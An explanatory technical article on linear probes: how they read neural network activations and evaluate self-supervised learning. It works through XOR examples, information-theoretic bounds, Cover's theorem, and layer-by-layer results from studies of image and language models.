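# Linear probes: reading neural network representations and evaluating self-supervised learning

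## What a linear probe is

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a neural network, the numbers its internal layers output, while the network itself stays fixed. If a probe can distinguish nouns from verbs using only one layer's output, that layer represents the distinction in a form that a simple rule can use. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, use probes to find out what information is easy to extract from each layer. Researchers who train networks on unlabelled data rank training methods by probe accuracy, a practice called linear evaluation.

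### Layers, activations and frozen weights

The smallest part of a neural network is the unit, which multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). Perhaps the most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A layer is a set of units that take the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs to the next layer.

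For any input, such as an image or a sentence, each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called the layer's activation. (Jurafsky and Martin use the word for the output of a single unit, but in work on probes it usually means the whole vector.) The activations of a chosen layer, taken as a description of the input, are called a representation or, in many papers, features.

Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is for an example with a known answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the loss to compute how a small change in each weight would affect it. These rates of change make up the gradient, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A network is frozen when its weights stay fixed while something else trains on its outputs.

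Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself. For example, the network can learn to fill in a word hidden from a sentence, with the original text supplying the right answer. Researchers then keep the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a representation for later use. Someone with a labelled task can fine-tune the encoder, which means continuing to train its weights on those labels, or freeze it and fit a linear probe to its outputs.

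### The formula, and why fitting it leaves the network alone

Suppose a layer outputs a vector h of d numbers, and the task has D classes. The probe is

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights with D rows and d columns, and b is a list of D biases. Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the activations, which, plus its bias, is the score of one class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In Jurafsky and Martin's example the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become, after rounding, 0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If the fifth class is the right one, the loss here is about 0.30; if the fourth is, it is about 2.3.

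Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The boundary between two classes is the set of activations at which their scores are equal. Because each score is a weighted sum plus a constant, this boundary is flat. It is a line if h has two numbers, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane if it has more. A linear probe measures linear separability, the degree to which a flat boundary can divide the classes. When the target is a quantity such as a temperature or a date, researchers drop the softmax and fit a linear regression to the same activations.

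Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced both the formula and the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they attached a probe to each of many layers of an image classifier. They compare probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. Like a thermometer, a probe should not change what it measures. If its loss sent a gradient back into the network, the layer under study would change to suit the probe, and the probe's accuracy would no longer describe the original network.

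A researcher can keep the probe's training from changing the network in two ways. If the network is still training, the researcher can put a stop-gradient operation between the layer and the probe. It passes the activations forward unchanged but blocks backpropagation, so the gradient of the probe's loss reaches only W and b. Alternatively, the researcher can update only the probe's parameters, which is enough when the network is already trained. In their diagrams, Alain and Bengio mark each arrow from a layer to a probe with the symbol for a diode, an electrical component that lets current flow in only one direction.

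Fitting the probe is also much easier than training the network. The activations are constants, so every score is a linear function of W and b. The loss on one example is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, minus the score of the correct class. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting a linear function and averaging over examples. A convex function has no local minima worse than its global minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck in one. Training a whole network is a non-convex problem, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that this difference affects initialization. Logistic regression, the two-class form of the same classifier, can start from weights of zero, whereas a network needs small random weights.

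Because the training loss is convex, two people who fit the same probe to the same activations should approach the same loss, so a gap between two layers comes from the layers and not from luck in the optimisation. People repeatedly suggested probes with several layers to Alain and Bengio, who thought the idea premature and gave as its drawback that training would no longer be convex. Convexity concerns only the training examples, so a probe with many weights and few examples can fit them perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

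### A worked example: the XOR of two bits

The exclusive or, XOR, of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Jurafsky and Martin trace the proof that no single unit with a linear boundary can compute XOR to Minsky and Papert's 1969 work. Suppose a rule outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. To be right on (0,1) and (1,0), it needs w2 + b > 0 and w1 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. To be right on (0,0) and (1,1), it needs b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These two results contradict each other, so no line classifies all four points correctly. A line can classify three correctly. For example, the rule that outputs 1 when x1 + x2 > 0.5 fails only on (1,1).

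Now put one layer of two ReLU units in front, with weights that Jurafsky and Martin take from Goodfellow and colleagues:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

| Input (x1, x2) | XOR | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The linear rule h1 − 2·h2 > 0.5 classifies all four points correctly. The layer maps both (0,1) and (1,0) to (1,0), and maps (1,1) to (2,1), so a straight line can now separate the classes. The weights here are set by hand, but a real network has to learn them through backpropagation.

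The ReLU is essential. Without it, the layer would be a linear function of the input, and a linear probe on the layer would be just another linear classifier on the input. Stacking more linear layers would not help, because the product of their weight matrices is a single weight matrix. A linear probe therefore cannot compute XOR from the layers of a purely linear network, however deep, just as it cannot from the raw bits.

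On the raw bits, the weights that minimise the cross-entropy are all zero. The four points are arranged so symmetrically that any other weights would raise the loss on some points by more than they lowered it on others. The fitted probe therefore gives both answers probability 0.5 everywhere, for a loss of 0.693 per point. It does no better than a coin toss, even though some lines classify three of the four points correctly, because minimising cross-entropy is not the same as maximising accuracy.

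On the layer's output, the score h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5 gives every point's correct class a probability of 0.62, for a loss of 0.474. Multiplying the weights and bias by ten raises the probability to 0.993 and cuts the loss to 0.007, and multiplying them again cuts it further. When the classes are perfectly separable, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so in practice people stop the fitting early or add a penalty on large weights. Alain and Bengio think that someone whose measurements help in understanding a model need not worry much about how close the probe comes to its optimum.

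### Why a later layer can score higher with no more information

The XOR layer made the label easier to read without adding anything to what the input already contained. That is true of layers in general, and it creates a puzzle. Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, in bits. The data processing inequality concerns three quantities in a chain X → Y → Z, where Z depends on X only by way of Y, and it guarantees that

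I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

By the data processing inequality, if Z is computed from Y alone, it cannot contain more information about X than Y does. In a frozen network, the chain runs from the label to the input and then through the layers, each computed from the one before. A later layer therefore cannot contain more information about the label than an earlier layer or the raw input. Yet Alain and Bengio found that in trained image classifiers, probes on later layers almost always made fewer errors than probes on earlier ones.

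Alain and Bengio answer with the example of a lion. Whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion is at most one bit of information. They show the lion as a picture and as a hex dump, the raw contents of a file written out as digits and letters. The hex dump contains more information, but only the picture would help a person recognize the lion in time to run. They conclude that computational convenience matters, not just entropy.

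Mutual information measures everything that could be extracted with unlimited computing power. A linear probe can only take weighted sums, and each layer of the network does some of the remaining computation in advance. In the XOR example, if the two input bits are random and fair, the input carries 2 bits of information. The layer's output takes three values, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so it carries 1.5 bits. The lost half bit is which input was 1 when the two differed, and the label does not depend on it. Information about the label is therefore 1 bit both before and after the layer, but the best linear rule classifies three of the four points correctly before the layer and all four after it.

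Alain and Bengio write that every layer has less information than its parent. This is slightly too strong, because the inequality allows the two to be equal, and in the XOR example they have equal information about the label. Their main point still holds, and it implies that a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent. The raw bits fully determine the XOR label, yet a linear probe fitted to them does no better than chance. Later work formally defined the amount of information that a restricted model can extract and called it usable information.

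Alain and Bengio note that, in ordinary training, the cross-entropy loss directly encourages linear separability only at the last layer, which has to feed a linear classifier. Any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were fitting simple models to the layers of a network before anyone called the models probes. In *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (2011), which extends a conference paper from the year before, Montavon, Braun and Müller applied kernel principal component analysis to each layer. This technique describes data points by their similarity to one another and ranks the resulting directions by how much of the variation each accounts for. They fitted a linear model to the d leading directions and recorded the error as d grew. They considered a representation good if it reached a low error with a small d. They used 10,000 handwritten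 digits and 10,000 small greyscale photographs, and trained three kinds of network: a plain one, one pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned, and a convolutional one, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. Deeper layers gave lower error with fewer directions.

Unlike a linear probe, the method starts with a non-linear step. On the four raw XOR points, the Gaussian kernel they used needs all four of its directions to classify every point correctly. After the ReLU layer, only three distinct points remain, so three directions are enough. The kernel method therefore detects the same improvement as the probe, but measures it by the number of directions needed rather than by how well a flat boundary separates the points.

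In hindsight, one of their experiments looks much like linear evaluation. They trained the networks only to detect whether an image had been flipped vertically, a task whose labels can be generated automatically, and then measured how useful each layer was for classifying images into the original ten classes. The early layers of the pretrained and convolutional networks got better at this classification, but the plain network's layers did not.

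In language research, probing began with word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) names Köhn (2015) and Gupta and colleagues (2015) as perhaps the first such studies. Both trained classifiers on embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties of the words. Until then, people had mostly judged embeddings by using them in some larger application, which gave less detailed information about them. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the internal states of a machine translation system to find out what syntax it had learned without having syntax built in, and other groups probed vectors for whole sentences.

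Alain and Bengio posted their paper in October of that year. They cited Montavon and colleagues as a similar starting point, but fitted the linear classifier directly to the activations, without a kernel. Their probes predicted the same classes the network was being trained on. They noted that probes could predict any other label too, and language researchers were already using them this way.

In Belinkov's notation, an original model f maps an input x to an output y, and f_l(x) is its representation of x at layer l. A probing classifier g, linear or not, maps f_l(x) to a property z, which may be unrelated to y. For example, f might classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable while g predicts each word's part of speech. The probe's score depends on g and its labelled training data, as well as on f and its training data.

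## Fitting probes to a network, layer by layer

Two people can probe the same network for the same property and report different numbers, because fitting a probe involves several choices that the network doesn't determine, including which activations to read and which score to publish.

### Choosing which activations to read

Much recent probing concerns transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and passes them through a stack of similar blocks. Each block outputs one vector per token. To probe a transformer, one therefore has to choose a block and turn its varying number of vectors into one.

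When the label belongs to a single token, as a part of speech does, the researcher can read that token's vector. When it belongs to the whole input, one common option is to read the last token's vector. In a language model that reads from left to right, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects one of nine sentences into a model's activations and tests whether a probe can identify the sentence from the last prompt token's vector at a later layer.

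The alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens. The average doesn't depend on which word comes last, but it dilutes a property that appears in only one or two tokens of a long text. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, chose averaging because they wanted the same procedure for 24 models, and only some image models have a special token that summarises the picture. They left all special tokens out of the average, including the markers for the beginning and end of a text.

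Another problem is that probes on convolutional layers can be very large. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers, called a channel, for each of its filters. In the first few layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, this output has a few million numbers. A probe with a million inputs and 1,000 classes has a billion weights, or about 4 gigabytes. Alain and Bengio suggest keeping a random subset of the numbers, the same for every image, or averaging each channel over the grid. A random subset ignores most of what the layer computed, and averaging discards where in the image something occurred. They also mention learning a projection to fewer dimensions, but warn that the projection matrix can take more storage than the probe.

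### Storing, splitting and standardising

A frozen network always gives the same activations for the same input, so it only has to process each input once. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, another image classifier, but could read stored activations for about 6,000 images per second from a local disk. At those speeds, ten passes over 100,000 images take almost three hours if the network runs every time, and about 20 minutes if it runs once and the probe trains on the stored activations.

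The researcher then splits the examples into training data for fitting the probe's weights, validation data for making every other choice, and test data used only for the final score. A random split is enough if the examples are independent. But if several examples come from the same document, a random split will put some in the training data and some in the test data, and the probe can score well by recognising the document. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* avoids this with passage-grouped cross-validation, in which the researchers divide the passages into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. In another experiment, they took the training and test sentences from separate pools. When the dataset is small, the score also depends on which examples happen to land in each set, so *Evaluating Generalization and Representation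 Stability in Small LMs* (2025) reports accuracy averaged over ten random splits.

Standardising means subtracting each activation's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The researcher should compute both on the training data alone, so that no information from the test data leaks into the fit. The main reason to standardise is that the usual penalty on large weights depends on the units of the activations. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 100 and another has one of 0.01. To move the score by 1 when the activation moves by one standard deviation, the first needs a weight of 0.01 and the second a weight of 100. A penalty on squared weights is then 100 million times as large for the second. Standardising removes that difference, but it also magnifies activations that barely vary, and some of those may be noise.

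### Fitting with a penalty, or with averages alone

The most common penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the cross-entropy. A small λ lets the probe overfit the training data, and a very large one pushes the weights towards zero. Researchers try a range of values, often spaced by factors of ten, and keep the one with the best validation score. The best value can differ between layers, so each layer needs its own search. In one experiment, Alain and Bengio instead used early stopping based on the error on 10,000 validation images.

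Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, describe Probe-Ably, a software package that uses a different penalty, the nuclear norm of the weight matrix W. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it roughly tracks the rank, the number of independent directions that the probe reads from the activations. The package fits probes over a range of penalties and plots accuracy against complexity. They find a comparison between two representations more convincing if it holds across the range, and advise comparing representations of the same size where possible, because a shorter vector may reach its best accuracy with a simpler probe. Testing 12 layers on 5 tasks with 50 penalty settings requires fitting 3,000 probes.

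With two classes, there is a cheaper direction that needs no optimisation. Let μ1 be the mean activation of the examples that have the property and μ0 the mean of those that lack it. The difference w = μ1 − μ0 serves as the weights, and an example counts as positive if it lies closer to μ1 than to μ0. Written out, the rule is

w · h > (|μ1|² − |μ0|²) / 2

which is a flat boundary like any other linear probe's. There is no penalty to tune, and with few examples two averages are much steadier than thousands of fitted weights. This is the best possible rule if the classes are equally common and both scatter around their means in the same round, bell-shaped cloud.

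The difference of class means can work badly as a probe when activations vary a lot within a class. In the XOR network of the previous section, the hidden layer maps the two inputs with label 1 to (1, 0), and the two with label 0 to (0, 0) and (2, 1). The class means are (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), so their difference is (0, −0.5). The resulting rule uses only h2 and misclassifies (0, 0), although the linear rule h1 − 2·h2 > 0.5 classifies all four inputs correctly. Linear discriminant analysis fixes this by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions along which members of the same class differ. Here, all the within-class variation is along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). With a small constant added to make the matrix invertible, the corrected direction is very close to (1, −2), the weights of the linear rule above.

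### Reporting on held-out data

Alain and Bengio think the validation loss is more meaningful to monitor than the training loss. For many experiments they report classification error instead of cross-entropy, because the error is often what people care about. A probe with 80% accuracy on 1,000 test examples has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from sampling noise, so a one-point gap between two layers may be due to chance. If both layers are tested on the same examples, their probes tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the gap is less noisy than that figure suggests.

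The layer should also be chosen on validation data. Probing every layer and reporting the highest test accuracy biases the result upwards, because the highest score is partly due to chance.

### How many examples a linear probe can memorise

A probe can perfectly separate a small enough training set even if the labels are random. Cover (1964) calculated how small the set must be in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force. The result is best known from Cover's journal paper of the following year, and Cover acknowledges in the report that the underlying count is older.

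Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. There are 2^N ways to assign the points to two classes. The number of these that a hyperplane can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ].

Cover states the formula for hyperplanes through the origin. A bias acts like one extra dimension, and the version here includes it.

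Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Consider a separable labelling of the existing N points. If one of its separating hyperplanes can pass through the new point, then a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, and the old labelling gives two separable labellings of N + 1 points. If none can, it gives only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a particular point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is C(N, d − 1), and

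C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

If no three points lie on one line, a line in the plane can separate all 8 two-class labellings of three points. When a fourth point is added, 6 of these labellings stay separable whichever label the new point gets, and the other 2 stay separable with only one of the two labels. A line can therefore separate 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. For the corners of a square, the two it can't separate are XOR and its opposite.

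Dividing the formula by 2^N gives the probability that a random labelling is separable, which equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The probability is 1 when N is d + 1 or less. When N is 2(d + 1), there are 2d + 1 tosses, and at most d heads is as likely as at least d + 1, so the probability is one half. Activations in language models often have 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe on them can separate any labelling of 4,097 examples in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194. The probability drops sharply around that point, from about 98% with 8,000 examples to about 1% with 8,400.

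So perfect training accuracy on 3,000 sentences is no evidence that a 4,096-dimensional layer represents anything about the label. Cover also defined a new point as ambiguous if two hyperplanes both separate the training data but classify the point differently. For random separable labellings in many dimensions, almost every new point is ambiguous until there are about two training examples per dimension, and about one in nine is still ambiguous at ten per dimension.

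With real labels, probes can do well on new data with far fewer examples than Cover's calculation suggests, because it leaves out the tendency of members of a category to cluster together, and because activations that lie near a lower-dimensional subspace behave as if d were smaller. But with so few examples, many hyperplanes fit the training data equally well, and the penalty determines which one the probe uses. Other researchers had recently shown that very large networks could fit random labels on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Alain and Bengio point out that a probe able to do so would give meaningless measurements. This is another reason to reduce the number of features.

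### Alain and Bengio's four networks

Their smallest example is a network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They put a probe before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. Before any training, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers of random weights, and the first ReLU made the biggest difference. This fits the argument about linear networks in the previous section. A low error alone is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything from training, which is why researchers compare probes with a random-initialisation baseline. After training, the error improved at every layer except for a minor kink just before the first fully connected layer's activation function.

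Alain and Bengio also tested a larger case, a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each ResNet block adds a correction r(x) to its input x and outputs x + r(x). They wanted to know whether successive blocks keep refining the same representation or change it fundamentally at some point. They averaged each channel of every block's output over the grid, fitted a probe to the averages, and measured the probe's error rate on the validation images.

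| Output of the blocks | Numbers per image after averaging | Probe error, block by block |
|---|---|---|
| Input image, 224 × 224 × 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 28 × 28 × 256 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| 28 × 28 × 512 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error falls at every step except the eighth block (add_8), where it rises from 0.76 to 0.77 as the grid shrinks and the number of channels doubles. One weakness of the design is that later probes get longer vectors. If the input went through the same averaging, its probe received only the mean amounts of red, green and blue, so we can learn little about the pixels from its error of 0.99. This problem doesn't affect the drops within each row, where the vector size is constant, and those drops account for most of the improvement. The error drops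 by 0.26 in the 1,024-channel row alone.

On Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features. They concede that this favours small layers, since the probe on one layer used a quarter of its roughly 4,000 features, while another layer had 426,320. Of the 17 places they probed, 13 had more than 100,000 features, which made those 13 roughly comparable. After about two weeks of training, the probes' error again fell almost monotonically with depth. Inception v3 also has an auxiliary branch, a second classifier attached partway up the network to help with training. They suspected that this branch might learn ahead of the main output, and the probe results showed it slightly ahead.

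Their last network had 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each and was trained on MNIST. They expected it to fail, since such a network would not normally train. They added a skip connection that carried the input past the first half of the layers straight to the second half, and the network then trained with ordinary gradient descent. The loss went down, but probes after 2,000 training steps showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half, even though its weights weren't zero.

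### Why accuracy need not rise all the way up

Alain and Bengio concluded from these experiments that linear separability increases monotonically with depth. They describe the representations as somewhat "greedy" because separability improves at each layer instead of only near the end, and they call for further research into why this happens.

They had measured a special case, however, because their probes predicted the same classes the networks were trained to predict. Even for those classes, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, earlier layers may hold the information in a non-linear form. If the probe predicts some other label, training doesn't require even the last layer to keep that label easy to read, or to keep it at all.

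The small XOR network shows both patterns. Its output is h1 − 2·h2, which equals the XOR of the bits. The table shows how many of the four inputs the best linear rule classifies correctly at each stage, for XOR and for AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1.

| Label | Input bits | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The network outputs 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no probe on the output, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. In the same frozen network, probe accuracy rises with depth for the label the network computes and falls for a label it doesn't use.

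In real networks, too, a property can become harder to read in later layers. Ferreira and colleagues probed the layers of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, for part of speech, and found that it was easier to read from earlier layers, in line with previous work. A network like this uses its last layer to predict words, so a property that was useful in earlier layers can be harder to read in the last one.

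### Middle layers in recent models

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored the output of every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models included transformers that read from left to right (Pythia and Llama 3), a transformer that sees the whole text at once (BERT), and a model that isn't a transformer (Mamba). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. These results support the claim about middle layers, but they aren't probe accuracies, because the tasks include not only classification but also clustering, which groups texts by how close their vectors are, and reranking, which sorts texts.

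Skean and colleagues' explanation is that left-to-right prediction makes a network compress its input in its middle layers. They measure compression with an entropy that is low when a few directions account for most of the variation among a text's token vectors. This entropy dips in Pythia's middle layers but stays fairly high throughout BERT. They then probed five image models on ImageNet. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, but peaked in the middle in AIM, the only one that predicts image patches in sequence. This supports their explanation, but BERT fits it less well. BERT doesn't predict from left to right, yet they say middle layers beat the last one in all their architectures.

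Odonnat and colleagues ran more than 144,000 linear probes and found a more complicated picture. They probed inside the transformer blocks as well as between them, at eight places per block. Each block has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Before each of these, a normalisation layer rescales the token vectors. The block adds both outputs to the residual stream, the running vector that passes from block to block and that most people probe. For language, they used 9 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and 24 classification tasks in 31 languages, and compared all the results with those from the residual stream at the end of the last block.

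Here are four of the nine models, with accuracy averaged over the tasks, in percent:

| Model | Residual stream, last block | Residual stream, 60% of the way up | Second normalisation layer, 60% of the way up | Best place of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

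Moving down to 60% depth in the residual stream gained only about half a point on average over the nine models, and made Llama 3 1B worse. Reading the second normalisation layer at that depth gained 2.4 points. A normalisation layer only rescales each token's vector, so it adds no information about the token. The gain plausibly comes from rescaling the vectors before they are averaged, which keeps tokens with very long vectors from dominating the average.

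Odonnat and colleagues call the "best place of all" figures oracle gains, because finding the best place requires the test accuracies, so the figures are upper bounds. The language experiments test about 250 places per model and task, and the highest test score will usually overstate the accuracy at that place, although averaging over 24 tasks reduces the effect. The 60% rule has a milder version of the same problem, because 60% is the average best depth of the same nine models on the same benchmark. A fixed rule that helps all nine models is unlikely to be luck, but its gain on a new model could be smaller than 2.4 points.

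Odonnat and colleagues probed 15 image models on 18 datasets, for 270 pairs. The best place to probe was the output of the non-linear function inside the feedforward network in 64.8% of pairs, most often in the last block. Always probing this output in the last block beat probing the usual residual stream in 63.7% of pairs. Skean and colleagues instead found the last layer best in most image models. The results probably differ because Skean and colleagues tested only on ImageNet, while Odonnat and colleagues included images far from what the models saw in pretraining. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the last residual stream of DINOv2 already scored 99.0%, and the best place beat it by 0.1 points. On Quickdraw, a set of rough drawings, the gain was 8.4 points on a baseline of 59.6%. Across the datasets, the gain rose with the average error of the baseline, with a rank correlation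 of 0.87. The best depth moved earlier as more noise or blur was added to the test photographs.

Probe accuracy does not peak in the middle layers of every language model. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, probes on GPT-2 improved steadily with depth, and those on the larger GPT-2 Medium approached 90% in the final layers. The test used synthetic inputs and small, old models, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it is a reason to plot accuracy at every layer before choosing one.

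Odonnat and colleagues also probed an image model before and after fine-tuning it on the dataset used for probing. Before fine-tuning, accuracy peaked in the middle layers if the data differed a lot from the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, it rose monotonically towards the last layers. By then the network had been trained on the same labels that the probes predicted, as had the networks that Alain and Bengio probed.

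## What a probe's accuracy measures

People draw three conclusions from an accurate probe: that the activations contain information about the label, that a linear rule can extract it, and that the representation is good. High accuracy on held-out data doesn't support all three equally.

High probe accuracy is strong evidence that the activations contain information about the label. A probe computes its predictions from the activations alone, so by the data processing inequality the predictions can't contain more information about the label than the activations do. If the probe is linear, high accuracy also shows that the information is linearly accessible, because the probe is itself a linear rule that predicts the label. It doesn't show that the network made the information accessible. In the XOR network, a linear rule can predict AND perfectly from the hidden layer, but another linear rule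 can predict it perfectly from the raw bits.

How good a representation is depends on the task. The XOR network's output is ideal for predicting XOR but poor for predicting AND. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) define the quality of a representation for a task in *DIRECTPROBE* by the performance and complexity of the best classifier on top of it. They note that the best representation by this standard is the label itself, which is too specialised to help with other tasks. They add that one representation may do best with a linear classifier while another needs a network with hidden layers. A ranking of representations can therefore depend on the probe.

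### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Many researchers prefer simple probes because a complex one might learn the task by itself, and its score would then reflect the probe more than the representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue the opposite. They take the goal of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a property T, such as a word's part of speech:

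I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the entropy of the property, the uncertainty about it before seeing anything, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that sees R. A real probe isn't ideal. Its expected cross-entropy loss equals H(T|R) plus the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is never negative, so

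I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's expected loss).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest one. For English parts of speech, H(T) is 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT's vectors had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A simpler probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would give a correct but looser bound of 3.11 bits. On this view, there is no reason to limit a probe's complexity. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks of varying depth and size and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

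Under Pimentel and colleagues' definition, BERT's vectors can't contain more information about any property than the sentence does, because BERT computes them from the sentence. They also assume that no two words in context get the same vector. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so a coincidence is vanishingly unlikely. Under this assumption, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors can't contain less information than the sentence either. We therefore know before running any experiment that the two amounts are equal. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, under their definition, looking for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical".

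The argument applies to any network that never maps two inputs to the same activations, trained or not. Some networks do merge inputs, as the XOR network's hidden layer does with (0, 1) and (1, 0), and Pimentel and colleagues ignore the limited precision of real computers, which can also merge inputs. But merging inputs can only remove information, so a perfect probe could show what information a network has discarded, but not what the network has computed.

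Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much BERT's vectors add to fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In theory the gain can't be negative, because the contextual vector determines which word it came from. But BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and its measured gain in Turkish was −0.13 bits. They attribute the negative values to the difficulty of fitting the probes with finite training data. On dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's gain was positive in every language, but at most 12% of the label's entropy.

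These results suggest that the definition leaves out what people want to know. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract without adding information about it, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously. They mention that Xu and colleagues may already have attempted this.

### Information that a restricted predictor can use

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. Each predictor in V takes X, or no input at all (written ∅), and returns probabilities for Y. The family must also let the observer ignore the input, so that if a predictor can output some distribution, another predictor in V always outputs that distribution. Logistic regression can do this by setting its weights to zero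 and using only the bias. The definitions are then

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest expected loss that predictors in V can approach when they see X

H_V(Y|∅) = the same without X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The last quantity is the predictive V-information, or usable information. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains linear regressions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it equals the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance the regression explains. Xu and colleagues show that V-information is never negative.

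For linear probes, V is the family of logistic regressions. The XOR network shows how usable information can rise from one layer to the next. With fair random bits, the XOR label has an entropy of 1 bit, and H_V(Y|∅) is also 1 bit because the best constant prediction is 0.5. A probe fitted to the raw bits also predicts 0.5 everywhere, so its loss is exactly 1 bit. The raw bits therefore contain 0 bits of usable information about the label, although their mutual information with it is 1 bit.

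The hidden layer makes the classes perfectly separable, so larger and larger weights bring the loss ever closer to 0 and the gain ever closer to 1 bit. The definition takes the limit, so the usable information is 1 bit. Here are both quantities, in bits, for the network's two labels:

| Label | Measure | Input bits | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Mutual information | 1 | 1 | 1 |
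| XOR | Linearly usable information | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | Mutual information | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| AND | Linearly usable information | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

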